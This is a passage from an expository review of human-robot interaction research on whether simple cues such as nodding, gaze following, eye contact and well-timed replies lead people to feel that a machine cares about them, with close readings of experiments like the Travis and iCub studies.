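# Simple behaviours that make people believe a machine cares about them

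## What does it mean to think that a machine cares?

People often credit machines with goodwill, the disposition to want what is good for another person, on slight evidence, such as a robot nodding while someone talks or a chatbot printing that it understands. A minimal cue is a simple observable behaviour, such as a nod or a turn of the head, that people read as social. In the 1940s, psychologists began to study how people read motives into moving shapes, and in the early 1990s, communication researchers began to study how people respond to computers. The experiments now cover robots, animated characters and chatbots. Most of them measured only one of several responses that are easy to confuse.

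In *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues (2016) sat students at an Israeli university, one at a time, opposite a desk robot called Travis, which is 28 centimetres tall and has a vaguely creature-like body and no face. They asked each student to describe a current problem, such as a quarrel or trouble with money. As the student spoke, Travis kept facing forward, swayed gently and nodded. After each part of the story, a tablet propped against the robot showed a line of text for five seconds, such as "I completely understand what you have been through". For other students, Travis did not move and only asked them to go on.

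### What the questionnaires measure

A student who is pleased with the nodding robot may simply like it. Robot researchers often measure liking with the likeability part of the Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck, Croft and Kulic assembled in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (2009) so that developers could compare robots. Participants rate the robot on a five-point scale between each of five pairs of opposed words: dislike and like, unfriendly and friendly, unkind and kind, unpleasant and pleasant, and awful and nice. Only the kind and friendly pairs have much to do with goodwill, and the score averages all five, so a robot can score higher because people find it cute. People tend to answer the five alike, and Bartneck and colleagues report internal consistencies (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum)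 between 0.84 and 0.92. This agreement is good evidence that the scale is reliable but weaker evidence of what it measures, because a halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities, would produce the same agreement.

Warmth comes closer to goodwill. People judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. Fiske (2006), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, ties warmth to perceived intent, meaning whether the other person means well, and competence to perceived ability. Both carry over to machines quite well. Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, had 36 people play with a ball-shaped robot under three slightly different control programs. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted which version a person would choose to meet again better than any of the Godspeed scales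 did. Studies define warmth differently, though. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, includes "trustworthy" and "caring" in its definition. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* measured a robot's warmth with the words friendly, well-intentioned, warm, good-natured and sincere, and removed "trustworthy" to keep warmth and trust separate.

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down. It need not involve warmth, since most people trust a lift without thinking it wishes them well. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) measured trust with money. Each of 400 Americans had ten tokens, worth a penny each, and could send any number of them to another player, described as either a human or an AI agent. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player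 could return some of it or nothing. Some participants read beforehand that the other player "wants what's best for you", others that it wanted what was best for itself. They sent an average of 6.32 tokens to the AI described as well-meaning and 3.47 to the one described as self-interested. For human players the gap was smaller, 6.31 against 4.85. So goodwill matters for trust in an AI, at least when only pennies are at stake. But these participants learned of the goodwill from a written sentence, so the study doesn't show whether a nod could persuade anyone of the same thing.

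Feeling cared for is a state of the person, whereas warmth is a judgement about the machine. Birnbaum and colleagues measured this feeling as perceived responsiveness, the extent to which someone feels understood, validated and cared for by a partner. The students in their study rated nine statements from 1 to 5, including "The robot was aware of what I am thinking and feeling". Another measure, the Working Alliance Inventory, comes from psychotherapy. It has 36 statements about how therapist and patient work together, and its bond scale covers the emotional tie between them. Bickmore and Picard (2004), in *Towards Caring Machines*, used it with Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Sixty people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, talked with Laura on their home computers every day for a month. For one bond item, they rated how much they agreed that Laura, "in her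 own unique way, is genuinely concerned about my welfare".

The phrase "in her own unique way" leaves that item open to interpretation, though it looks like a test of whether participants believe Laura is really concerned about them. When the experimenters asked people at the end of the month whether Laura had really cared about them, one answered "Yes, as much as a computer can care". Another thought "there was an illusion there that she did", and a third said no, because Laura had a script. The first two could well have ticked the same box on the questionnaire. It seems quite possible to feel cared for, and to enjoy it, while believing that nobody actually cares. If a rating scale mixes the feeling with the belief, researchers can't use it to distinguish such a person from someone who believes the machine cares.

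### Care and the appearance of care

Bickmore and Picard distinguish authentic caring from interface behaviours that make people perceive caring, and they set out to study only the behaviours. Those they list include expressing empathy, nodding, looking concerned, leaning forward, and talking about the time since the last meeting, all of which a designer can program. Throughout their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) similarly distinguish what a machine observably does from the intention or understanding that people read into it.

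Whether a machine could care in the fuller sense depends on what care is. Some people think it requires feeling. In the survey *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two respondents refused to call any AI agent socially intelligent, however it behaved, because they thought social intelligence needs genuine feeling or a humanlike inner life. Others might say that care is a lasting disposition to notice what a person needs and act on it, even when that is inconvenient, and that a machine could have one without feeling anything. The experiments on minimal cues cannot show which view is right, but on either view a nod alone would be poor evidence of care.

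### Moving triangles and polite computer users

The research has two roots, and the older is a film of about two and a half minutes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) used cardboard cut-outs to animate a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc. The shapes chase and strike one another and pass in and out of a rectangle with a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 women students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl.

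In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other students to treat the shapes as persons and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. Seventeen found the small triangle brave or spirited, and five called it protective, loyal or devoted. Heider and Simmel attributed the impression of bravery to the small triangle's movements, because it hits back at a larger opponent and defends the disc. A few people therefore saw something like goodwill in a piece of cardboard, though only after being told to see the shapes as persons. The small triangle's devotion was also for the disc, so the film provides no evidence about people feeling that a machine cares about them.

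The other root is the idea that computers are social actors, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University developed in the early 1990s. In a Stanford seminar, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) said that even people who know computers well judge them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) added that "minimal social cues" are enough to trigger such rules, without an elaborate artificial character. The best-known example is politeness. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they would praise a dinner more highly if the host asked about it.

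Citing 35 studies, Reeves and Nass concluded that everyone responds socially and automatically to media, even while believing that it makes no sense to do so. They therefore rejected anthropomorphism, which they defined as the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, as the explanation. Nass and Moon (2000) later wrote in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". This claim is about behaviour, and being polite to a computer does not require believing that it means well, any more than apologising to a chair does. Some later attempts to repeat the classic results have failed.

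### Why a machine could set off the response

Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that acted socially was a person, so humans never needed a way to check. Seeing friends too readily is also the safer mistake, because mistaking a bush for a person does little harm, while failing to notice a friendly stranger may mean losing an ally. On this account, people respond to a nodding robot because natural selection shaped them to respond to nodding people.

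Ordinary learning could also explain the response. Most people who nod at the right moments really are listening, so among humans a nod has some cue validity, meaning that it imperfectly predicts the quality people infer from it. People would learn this over a lifetime of conversation. A robot's motor, however, can tilt its head whether or not anything has taken in the words. If the response is learned, it should fade in people who live for years with machines that nod at everything, whereas an evolved response might last longer. The early experiments do not separate the two explanations, and neither does evidence that the response is automatic. In *Robots are Always Social*, Erel, Shem Tov and colleagues (2019) found that people could not help seeing social meaning in a ball rolling on a dome, even when it slowed them down at a task with a cash reward. But learned skills, such as reading,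 can become automatic too.

Some cues are also more powerful than others. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) use "cue" for the physical feature, such as a nod, and "social signal" for the meaning an observer takes from it ("it is paying attention"). They propose that a face, a gaze, a gesture, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape can each trigger a social response on its own, whereas motion, wording and size do so only in some circumstances. Heider and Simmel's film is a difficult case for this scheme, because it showed little except motion and nearly every viewer saw people in it. Lombard and Xu answer that motion has strong effects when it seems to reveal a purpose. They offer their scheme as a set of propositions for others to test.

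### How to read the experiments

Travis understood nothing the students told it. An operator in a control room watched them through cameras, made the robot nod and picked its replies from a prepared list. This is a Wizard-of-Oz study, an experiment in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. The method lets researchers test a behaviour before anyone can automate it, but it also meant that a person judged when the robot should nod.

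Students in the comparison group met a motionless Travis, so they went without the nods, the timing and the sympathetic words all at once, and a difference between the groups cannot show which of these mattered. A yoked control can isolate the timing. The robot replays to one person the behaviours it produced with somebody else, so the nods are the same but are no longer linked to what the present speaker is doing. Scheunemann and colleagues came near this design with their ball-shaped robot. In one of their three conditions, the control program replayed adjustments from an earlier session, although the robot still reacted to its sensors. Seven of the 36 participants liked that version best, 11 and 13 preferred the other two, and five had no preference. This split is too even to show that people cared about the difference.

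Researchers usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations:

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

Birnbaum and colleagues asked how much the students would want Travis for company when alone or under stress. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.20 after the nodding robot and 1.79 after the motionless one. Dividing the difference of 0.41 by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread and is almost exactly 1 here, gives a *d* of 0.41. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random student from the first group would give a higher rating than a random student from the second about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Despite this difference, both averages are well below the middle of the scale, and most of these students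 did not much want the robot's company whether or not it nodded.

Among all 102 students, the correlation (*r*) between perceived responsiveness and the wish for Travis's company was 0.43. Correlation describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. To compute it, a researcher expresses each person's two scores as standard deviations above or below the mean, multiplies them, and averages the products across people. Squaring 0.43 gives about 0.18, the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Part of that overlap exists because the nodding and kind words had raised both ratings. Many students evidently felt heard by the robot but had no great wish to see it again.

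### Warmth and alignment

Alignment is how far an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its users, developers and the public intend and would endorse. Oversight is when people evaluate, monitor, correct or stop such a system. Research on nodding robots developed separately from both subjects, but the idea of warmth connects them. Samson and Zaleskiewicz explain that people judge others as warm to the degree that the others' interests seem to match their own. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, found the same for machines across nine studies. People saw AI systems that pursued interests in line with human ones as warmer, and those that operated independently of human oversight as more competent.

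Asking whether a machine is warm is therefore partly asking whether it is aligned. People who know a machine's goals can reasonably judge its warmth from them. But people who oversee an AI system seldom know its goals for certain, and they may be tempted to guess them from how warm the system seems. The accuracy of that guess depends on what made the system seem warm, since a designer can make a machine nod without changing its goals at all.

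## Does a robot that looks where you look seem friendlier?

People who talk about something in front of them tend to look at it together. Gaze following, or looking at what another person has just looked at, begins at about six months of age, and between people it is fair evidence of shared interest. A machine can do the same with an eye-tracker, which measures where a person is looking, and a rule for where to point its own eyes. Researchers can therefore change this one behaviour while keeping the robot's face, words and task the same, unlike in the experiment with Travis, which combined nods and kind words.

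### Jimmy and Dylan

In *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018) showed 32 people a picture of the face of iCub, a humanoid robot. A photograph of an object appeared on each side of the face. Participants decided which object they liked better, looked back at the face, waited for a tone and then looked at their choice as fast as they could. About a third of a second after their eyes began to move, the robot's eyes moved to either the same object or the other one. Participants then looked back at the face in their own time, which started the next trial.

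The experimenters said there were two robots that looked alike but had different names and personalities. In fact, they used the same picture for both. "Jimmy" looked at the chosen object in 80% of its trials and "Dylan" in 20%.

The researchers timed how long people looked at the chosen object before turning back to the robot. The average was 1,481 milliseconds with Jimmy and 1,776 with Dylan, so people returned to the follower about a sixth sooner. If the two robots had the same effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about twice in a thousand such experiments (*p* = 0.002). What the robot had done on the latest trial mattered less. People took 1,603 milliseconds when it had just followed them and 1,654 when it had not, a difference that was not significant by the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. They seem to have learned how each robot generally behaved. But a quick return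 measures attention, and people can attend quickly to something they don't like. Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska also say that imitation could explain the result, since people act faster when they expect something to copy them.

Participants rated each robot on the five items of the Godspeed likeability scale, which were added up to give a total from 5 to 25. The median was 18 for Jimmy and 17.5 for Dylan. This difference is tiny, since raising a single rating by one step adds a whole point. It was significant (*p* = 0.046) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions, would have given a *p* of about 0.09. Ratings of how humanlike the robots were differed more, with medians of 15 and 13.

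When the experimenters asked people directly which robot they preferred, 15 chose Jimmy, 4 chose Dylan and 13 had no preference. This is a clearer difference than in the ratings, perhaps because a direct comparison reveals slight preferences. The gap was smaller when people were asked which robot they would rather meet again, with 18 choosing Jimmy and 12 choosing Dylan. Those who chose Jimmy mostly found it cooperative, reliable and pleasant. Those who chose Dylan often mentioned its challenging or competitive behaviour, so at least a few people seem to have enjoyed the opposition.

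Participants also gave one adjective for each robot. For Jimmy, 15 of the 21 humanlike adjectives were positive, compared with 7 of 19 for Dylan. The positive ones included "reliable" and "loyal", which are closer to goodwill than most items on the likeability scale. But the experimenters had encouraged such words by telling participants beforehand to expect two personalities. One participant called Jimmy the more misleading of the two.

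### The same task with a physical robot

A year later Willemse and Wykowska (2019) published a version with a real iCub, in *In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow our gaze*. The robot faced the participant across a table with a screen on either side. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and looked at whichever screen they liked, and the robot then turned its head towards one of the screens. It introduced itself by name, and between the two halves of the session the experimenter pretended to change its identity by typing vigorously. Willemse and Wykowska tested 37 people and excluded 12, ten of them for having too few usable trials.

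Among the remaining 25, mean likeability was 20.5 for Jimmy and 18.7 for Dylan, with a *d* of 0.54. This *d* divides the difference in means by how much the gap between the two robots varied from person to person. The formula applied earlier to Travis, which uses the spread of the ratings themselves, gives about 0.49. Both count as medium effects. Nineteen of the 25 people (76%) preferred Jimmy and six preferred Dylan. Among all 37, 78% preferred Jimmy, so the exclusions do not explain the preference.

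The two experiments can't show whether the robot's physical presence caused the larger effect, because this robot also spoke and moved its whole head, and the participants were different people. The timing result only partly held up. People did not look back sooner at Jimmy overall, but they did look back sooner when Jimmy had just followed their gaze (1,753 milliseconds) than when it had not (1,829). With Dylan, whether it had just followed their gaze made no significant difference.

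Willemse and Wykowska also tested whether people credited the follower with more of a mind. Participants saw picture sequences of iCub and moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and one that referred to mental states. On average, their answers were 40.4% of the way towards mental states for Jimmy, the follower, and 37.9% for Dylan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also didn't find Jimmy more humanlike, although participants in the first experiment had. Willemse and Wykowska point out that looking at pictures may have been too different from sitting across a table from the robot for a small change to show. Still, participants liked Jimmy better without seeing more of a mind in it, and it is hard to believe that a robot cares about you without believing that it has mental states.

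### Is the follower friendly or the other one contrary?

Dylan is an odd standard of comparison because in the first experiment it looked at the rejected object four times out of five. People may have found Dylan irritating without feeling any particular warmth for Jimmy. If so, they would like a robot that follows their gaze no more than one that doesn't react to it.

Grynszpan, Martin and Fossati (2017) had already raised this problem about earlier studies with human faces, and they tried a fairer comparison in *Gaze leading is associated with liking*. Nineteen people looked at sets of three consumer goods, such as watches or phones, and picked a favourite while an animated man on the screen looked at the goods too. In some blocks he followed the participant's gaze after a two-second delay. In others, which were close to a yoked control, his eyes replayed movements recorded from two real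 people viewing the same kind of scene, so his gaze wandered naturally instead of systematically going the other way.

Participants marked their answers on a ten-centimetre line from "Not at all" to "Totally". They rated the man's pleasantness at 6.58 when he followed their gaze and 5.99 when he did not (*p* = 0.035), so they still liked him somewhat more when the alternative was mere indifference. Ratings of trustworthiness and closeness did not change significantly, but gaze following may still affect them. Average trustworthiness rose by about 0.56, almost as much as pleasantness, and closeness rose by about 0.9. The answers to these two questions varied too much for a sample of 19 people to show whether there was an effect.

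In a study by Grynszpan and colleagues, the faces of two animated men mattered more than whether they followed the participant's gaze. Participants rated the man with softer, more babyish features 1.35 points more pleasant, over twice the gain from gaze-following. They also found him more trustworthy, though they had only his face and a few minutes of looking at watches to judge by.

Earlier experiments found that people trust faces that follow their gaze more than faces that look the other way. Grynszpan and colleagues did not clearly replicate this, and they suggest this is because their animated man's gaze did not help participants with the task. In the earlier experiments, the follower's face also showed participants what kind of eye movement the task required. If they are right, those participants trusted the face because it gave them useful information, which is closer to judging competence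 than warmth.

Each kind of comparison rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. Jimmy and Dylan both moved in response to the participant, so responsiveness alone cannot explain why people preferred Jimmy. Dislike of contrary gaze cannot explain the preference in the other experiment, because the comparison there was not contrary. But people may still dislike contrary gaze and like any gaze that responds to them, without especially liking being followed. A better test would compare a follower, a contrary partner and an indifferent one in the same task.

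Pereira, Oertel and colleagues (2020) also compared a responsive robot with an indifferent one, and they asked questions more closely related to care. For *Effects of Different Interaction Contexts when Evaluating Gaze Models in HRI*, they filmed an actor solving a puzzle with advice from a robot head. In one video the robot looked at the actor when he or she spoke, followed the actor's gaze and watched the pieces as they moved. In the other it said the same words but glanced around in a plausible way without responding. Forty people watched both videos online, and 80% chose the responsive robot as the one "more emotionally involved with the human". Only 60% thought it perceived more of what the human was feeling, which is not significantly different from an even split.

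It is odd that the observers found one robot more emotionally involved but hardly more aware of anyone's feelings. This may be partly because they had to pick a robot, so 80% of them could choose the same one even if they thought neither was much involved. They were also judging how the robot treated somebody else. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, adults who worked with the responsive robot felt a stronger sense of being with another, known as social presence. Pereira and colleagues could not confirm this effect when they repeated the study with children at a school.

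### Eye contact

Following someone's gaze usually alternates with looking them in the eye. In *The importance of mutual gaze in human-robot interaction*, Kompatsiari, Tikhanoff and colleagues tested eye contact on its own. Twenty-four people sat opposite a physical iCub robot and identified letters on screens at its sides. Before turning to a screen, the robot either looked into the participant's eyes or looked down. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their engagement with the robot at 7.0 after blocks with eye contact and 5.62 after blocks without it. The difference is large, but engagement could mean pleasure, interest or being more alert.

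Kompatsiari and colleagues then asked participants whether the robot had been thinking like a human or processing like a machine. Fourteen said it was a machine throughout. Nine wavered, and seven of them mentioned eye contact as the reason. One answer was unclear, and none of the other participants consistently believed the robot was thinking like a human.

The effect of eye contact may depend on the robot being physically present. In earlier experiments with the physical iCub, eye contact changed how people's attention shifted when the robot looked to one side. In two further experiments with the robot's face on a screen, people's attention still followed its glance, but eye contact beforehand made no difference.

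Well-timed eye contact can still communicate intent on a screen, however. In *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, Caruana, Hechler and colleagues (2025) analysed the responses of 137 people who played a building game online with an animated partner, sometimes humanlike and sometimes modelled on iCub. Three blocks stood on a shelf. The partner shifted its gaze three times, and the participant decided whether it was asking for a block or only looking. The table gives the share of trials in which people handed over a block.

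| What the partner did | Humanlike partner | Robot partner |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at three blocks, no eye contact | 26% | 28% |
| Eye contact, then two different blocks | 41% | 42% |
| Two different blocks, then eye contact | 56% | 57% |
| One block, eye contact, a different block | 63% | 64% |
| Eye contact, one block, eye contact | 90% | 89% |
| One block, eye contact, the same block | 96% | 96% |

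Eye contact between two looks at the same block was almost always enough for participants to see a request, and it worked equally well for both partners. Part of its effect may come from the second look, since, as Caruana and colleagues acknowledge, they did not include a partner that looked twice at one block without making eye contact. The participants were also judging what the partner wanted from them, and people can recognise a request without believing that whoever makes it cares about them.

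More eye contact is not always better either. For *Robotic gaze and human views*, researchers at the Vienna University of Technology recruited 101 people to tell the humanoid robot Pepper about a favourite film, and analysed the answers of 96. Depending on the group, the robot looked away for 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of every ten seconds. Human listeners look away about 30% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how attentive or capable they found Pepper, or in how comfortable they felt. But people said less and stopped sooner when Pepper stared at them almost constantly than when it looked at them for half the time or a little less.

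The researchers conclude that the amount of gaze has no medium or large effect on people's opinions of the robot. This goes somewhat beyond their data, because they calculated that they would have needed about 200 people to detect a medium effect reliably. Pepper also moved its gaze on a fixed timer, regardless of the story. A robot that looked up at the surprising part might have done better. The longer people talked, the less attentive they thought Pepper was, and the researchers suspect that people missed the nods and murmurs of a human listener.

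### From looking to wanting

Children respond to simple gaze movements too. In *A Simple Nod of the Head*, Zaga and colleagues (2017) showed 72 children videos of a robot with few human features. In some videos the robot made social movements, meant to show engagement with a person, and in others it made pointing movements, which directed attention to the task. The social movements made the robot seem more alive and likeable, and both kinds made it seem more helpful. A robot that turns towards the right object is helpful in much the same way as a signpost, so seeming helpful doesn't show that the children thought it meant well.

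A stricter test is whether children think the robot wants anything. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) showed 58 Italian children aged three to five videos of a woman, a man or the humanoid robot Robovie looking at one of two objects, then asked which object the gazer preferred. The children consistently chose the object the human had looked at, but did not do so for the robot. Children who credited the human with more mental states were better at inferring the human's preference, but crediting the robot with more mental states made no such difference. Adults in a similar experiment inferred preferences from both. They may do so less readily for robots, since people in the six experiments of *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* took longer to work out what a robot was looking at or about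 to do than they did for a human.

The researchers in these gaze experiments never asked people whether the robot cared about them. The nearest measures were emotional involvement, which the online observers judged on someone else's behalf, and attentiveness, which did not reliably depend on how much Pepper looked at people. The evidence for attention and liking is better, though the effects on liking range from barely detectable to medium and come from small samples.

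There is also reason to expect gaze to have less effect on whether people believe a robot cares about them than on whether it seems friendly. Where a person looks is a good guide to what they are attending to but a poor guide to why. A nurse and a pickpocket, for example, may both watch you closely. When a robot's eyes follow yours, you can correctly infer that it is tracking your gaze, and you may find that pleasant, but you have to guess its reason, if it has one.

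## Does a well-timed response feel like concern?

A listener's eyes show what has caught their attention, and nods, murmurs and short remarks can show that they are following what the speaker is saying. These are contingent responses, meaning that their timing or content depends on what the other person has just done. Between people, such responses are some sign of concern, because people tend to listen more closely to those they care about. A machine, however, can time a nod just by detecting a pause or a drop in the speaker's pitch.

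The closest test of whether such responses feel like concern is the experiment with Travis, the faceless desk robot that nodded and displayed kind words while students described a problem.

### Confiding in Travis

Birnbaum and colleagues told 102 students that the study was testing a new algorithm for understanding speech. Each student talked for up to seven minutes and divided the story into three parts, such as what had happened, how they felt about it and what it might lead to. They ended each part by saying "and that's it", supposedly so the robot could start processing their words. The hidden operator then chose the robot's reply. The responsive robot replied sympathetically, while the unresponsive one stayed motionless and only asked the student to go on.

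In a second study, 74 single students told Travis about a recent dating experience that had made them feel attractive. The responsive robot now displayed congratulations, such as "What a pleasant experience!", and the unresponsive one again only asked for the next part. The table gives the average for the responsive robot, then the unresponsive one, with *d* in brackets.

| Measure | Scale | Study 1: a problem | Study 2: a dating success |
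|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived responsiveness | 1–5 | 3.23, 1.89 (1.79) | 3.50, 2.16 (1.62) |
| Robot's sociability | 1–7 | 4.45, 3.10 (1.30) | 4.26, 3.06 (1.32) |
| Robot's competence | 1–7 | 4.18, 3.28 (1.00) | 3.72, 2.60 (1.31) |
| Robot's attractiveness | 1–7 | 2.98, 2.81 (0.17) | 2.38, 1.97 (0.36) |
| Student's approach behaviour | 1–5 | 3.14, 2.62 (0.86) | 2.81, 2.01 (0.90) |
| Student's openness | 1–5 | 3.75, 3.60 (0.19) | – |
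| Wish for the robot's company | 1–5 | 2.20, 1.79 (0.41) | – |
| Student's view of their own appeal | 1–5 | – | 3.50, 3.06 (0.59) |

The differences in attractiveness and openness could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. The effect on perceived responsiveness is very large. In Study 1, a random student from the responsive robot's group would give a higher rating than a random student from the other group about 90 times in 100. But the responsive robot's average of 3.23 is only just above the middle of the scale. Much of the difference comes from the other group's low average of 1.89, which is close to "not at all".

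Part of the difference was also almost inevitable, because the responsive robot displayed text about understanding the student and the questionnaire then asked how aware the robot had been of the student's thoughts and feelings. Birnbaum and colleagues use this comparison mainly to check that students noticed how the two versions of the robot differed.

The sociability scale averages ratings of how cooperative, sociable, friendly and warm the robot seemed, so it comes fairly close to measuring warmth. Ratings of competence rose too, but this may have little to do with goodwill. The students believed they were trying out speech-recognition software, and a reply that fitted their story was evidence that the software worked. When they reported that the robot had understood them, some may have been judging how well the software worked. In the second study, perceived responsiveness correlated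 more closely with competence (*r* = 0.83) than with sociability (0.70), but in the first it correlated more closely with sociability (0.77) than with competence (0.64).

They also behaved differently. Two judges who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and gave each student a single score for sitting close to the robot, leaning towards it, smiling and keeping eye contact. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a questionnaire. But in Study 1 the score was almost unrelated to how much students said they wanted the robot's company, for example on a visit to the dentist (*r* = 0.09). People may smile at a nodding robot and look at it longer because it is amusing or because it moves.

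### Confidence after the conversation

After talking to Travis in Study 2, students recorded a two-minute video introducing themselves to possible romantic partners. They then rated how appealing a viewer would find them. Those who had met the responsive robot gave themselves 3.50 out of 5 on average, and the others 3.06. These self-ratings show greater confidence but not necessarily a better video.

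Birnbaum and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the feeling of being understood. The responsive robot raised perceived responsiveness by 1.33 points. Among students who had met the same version of the robot, each extra point of perceived responsiveness went with 0.25 extra points of self-rated appeal. Multiplying the two gives 0.33 of the 0.44-point gap, and the remaining 0.11 could easily be chance. The first figure is an experimental effect, but the second is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned students to feel understood. A cheerful student, for example, might rate both the robot and the video generously.

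It is also unclear which robot changed the students' confidence. The study had no third group that never met the robot, so the gap could mean that the nodding robot raised confidence or that the still one lowered it. A student who describes a romantic success and gets only a request for the next part may feel deflated. Birnbaum and colleagues compare this treatment to "the cold shoulder", and they took particular care afterwards to make sure that these students felt good about taking part.

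For *A Non-Humanoid Robotic Object for Providing a Sense Of Security*, Manor, Megidish and colleagues (2022) worked with an animator and an expert on attachment theory, which deals with the bonds that make people feel safe. They designed a simple robot that leaned, gazed and nodded attentively, and compared people's experience of it with their experience of an unresponsive robot. They also measured people's sense of security implicitly, without relying on what people said about it, and compared both groups with a third that met no robot.

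Manor and colleagues conclude that a simple robot could increase people's sense of security. Their design combines three gestures, so we can't tell whether the nods mattered. People can also feel secure or confident around a robot without believing that it cares about them, just as children often feel safer with a night light on.

### What the comparison with a still robot leaves open

The responsive Travis combined several movements and words, so its effects can't be attributed to any one of them. Two more groups, one with nods and neutral text and the other with kind text and no nods, would have begun to separate the effects of the movements from those of the words.

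The timing of the nods may have had little effect. *Machines as a Source of Consolation*, a conference report by Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues on the same experiment with 102 students, states that Travis nodded three times per conversation, at roughly the same points each time. That is few nods for a story that could last seven minutes, and they depended only loosely on what the student was saying. The text replies depended more on the story, since the operator, according to the journal article, adjusted them slightly when necessary. The journal article describes the unresponsive robot as making no gestures, whereas the conference report mentions a slight sway.

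The conference report also explains why the comparison robot did so little. In an earlier experiment, Hoffman, Birnbaum and Vanunu had 34 people confide in a robot that reacted either positively or negatively. The negative version looked away and made dismissive comments, and people found it less responsive and less attractive. When Birnbaum and colleagues tried the same comparison in a pilot study with 26 people, both versions seemed equally responsive. They suspected that people had taken the turned head for "lending an ear", because Travis has prominent ears. They then replaced the negative version with one that hardly reacted, and people did see a difference in responsiveness.

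A pilot study this small can miss all but very large effects, so it does not prove that turning away works as well as nodding. But its result fits Birnbaum and colleagues' warning that some people may see any movement of the robot, "even a distancing one", as responsive. The *d* of 1.79 comes from comparing a kind robot with an inert one. The gap between a kind robot and a rude one could be much smaller, because even a rude reaction shows the speaker that something has registered.

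The conference report also raises the possibility that a robot comforts people partly because it is not a person. Birnbaum and colleagues assume that people know robots aren't conscious, so a robot can support people without seeming to judge them. It may also suit people who find the demands of intimacy frightening.

### Movement that follows, opposes or stops

One way to test whether any movement is enough is to include a robot that moves in the wrong direction. For *In Good Company?*, Lehmann, Saez-Pons and colleagues (2015) filmed the service robot Care-O-bot 3, which has no face and no clear head, next to an actor arranging plastic flowers. In one video the robot turned and bent its torso towards whatever the actor was handling, much as the iCub robot Jimmy followed people's gaze. In another it always turned the other way, and in a third it stayed still. The 119 online participants watched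 all three videos and rated the robot from 1 to 5 on the Godspeed scales.

Mean likeability was 3.47 for the robot that followed the actor, 2.56 for the one that turned away and 2.20 for the motionless one. Moving in the wrong direction was better than not moving (*d* is about 0.5), but moving in the right direction made a larger difference (about 1.3). Ratings of intelligence fell in the same order, from 3.13 to 2.42 and 2.00. Participants also rated how close the actor and the robot seemed by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness. The averages were 2.91, 1.92 and 1.17, so even the robot that followed the actor did not seem especially close.

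These results suggest that movement helps on its own, as the pilot study with Travis hinted, and that its direction matters more. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the robot that turned away timed its movements as precisely as the one that followed. Lehmann and colleagues considered using random movement but dropped the idea, partly because it distracted the actor. So, as with Jimmy and his contrary twin Dylan, people may simply have disliked the contrary robot.

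The participants were also onlookers who saw the three versions in a row, which makes differences easy to notice. Lehmann and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists for roboticists and philosophers, so most of them probably had an academic interest in the subject.

Wills, Baxter and colleagues also used a nearly motionless robot for comparison in a field experiment on giving money, *Socially Contingent Humanoid Robot Head Behaviour Results in Increased Charity Donations*. They put a robot head near the entrance to a public event on a university campus. Over 13 hours, it asked visitors to give to an autism charity, switching between two modes every 15 minutes. It said the same words in both. In the contingent mode, it turned to people as they came into view, glanced from one to another, moved its eyebrows and returned smiles. In the other mode, it moved only its lips. Each mode had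 its own collection bucket.

The contingent mode brought in 32.2% more money, but the total across both modes was only £61.41. The two buckets must have held about £35 and £26.50, and a single £10 donation could account for the difference. Wills and colleagues did not record how many people gave or how much each gave, so we can't tell whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Even a real increase in donations might have nothing to do with warmth. Several visitors called the robot "creepy" or "scary", particularly in the contingent mode, when it tried to make eye contact. Wills and colleagues also cite evidence that pictures of eyes on a collection bucket increase donations. People may give more when they feel watched, and they can feel watched by something without thinking that it wishes them well.

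### The same movements at other moments

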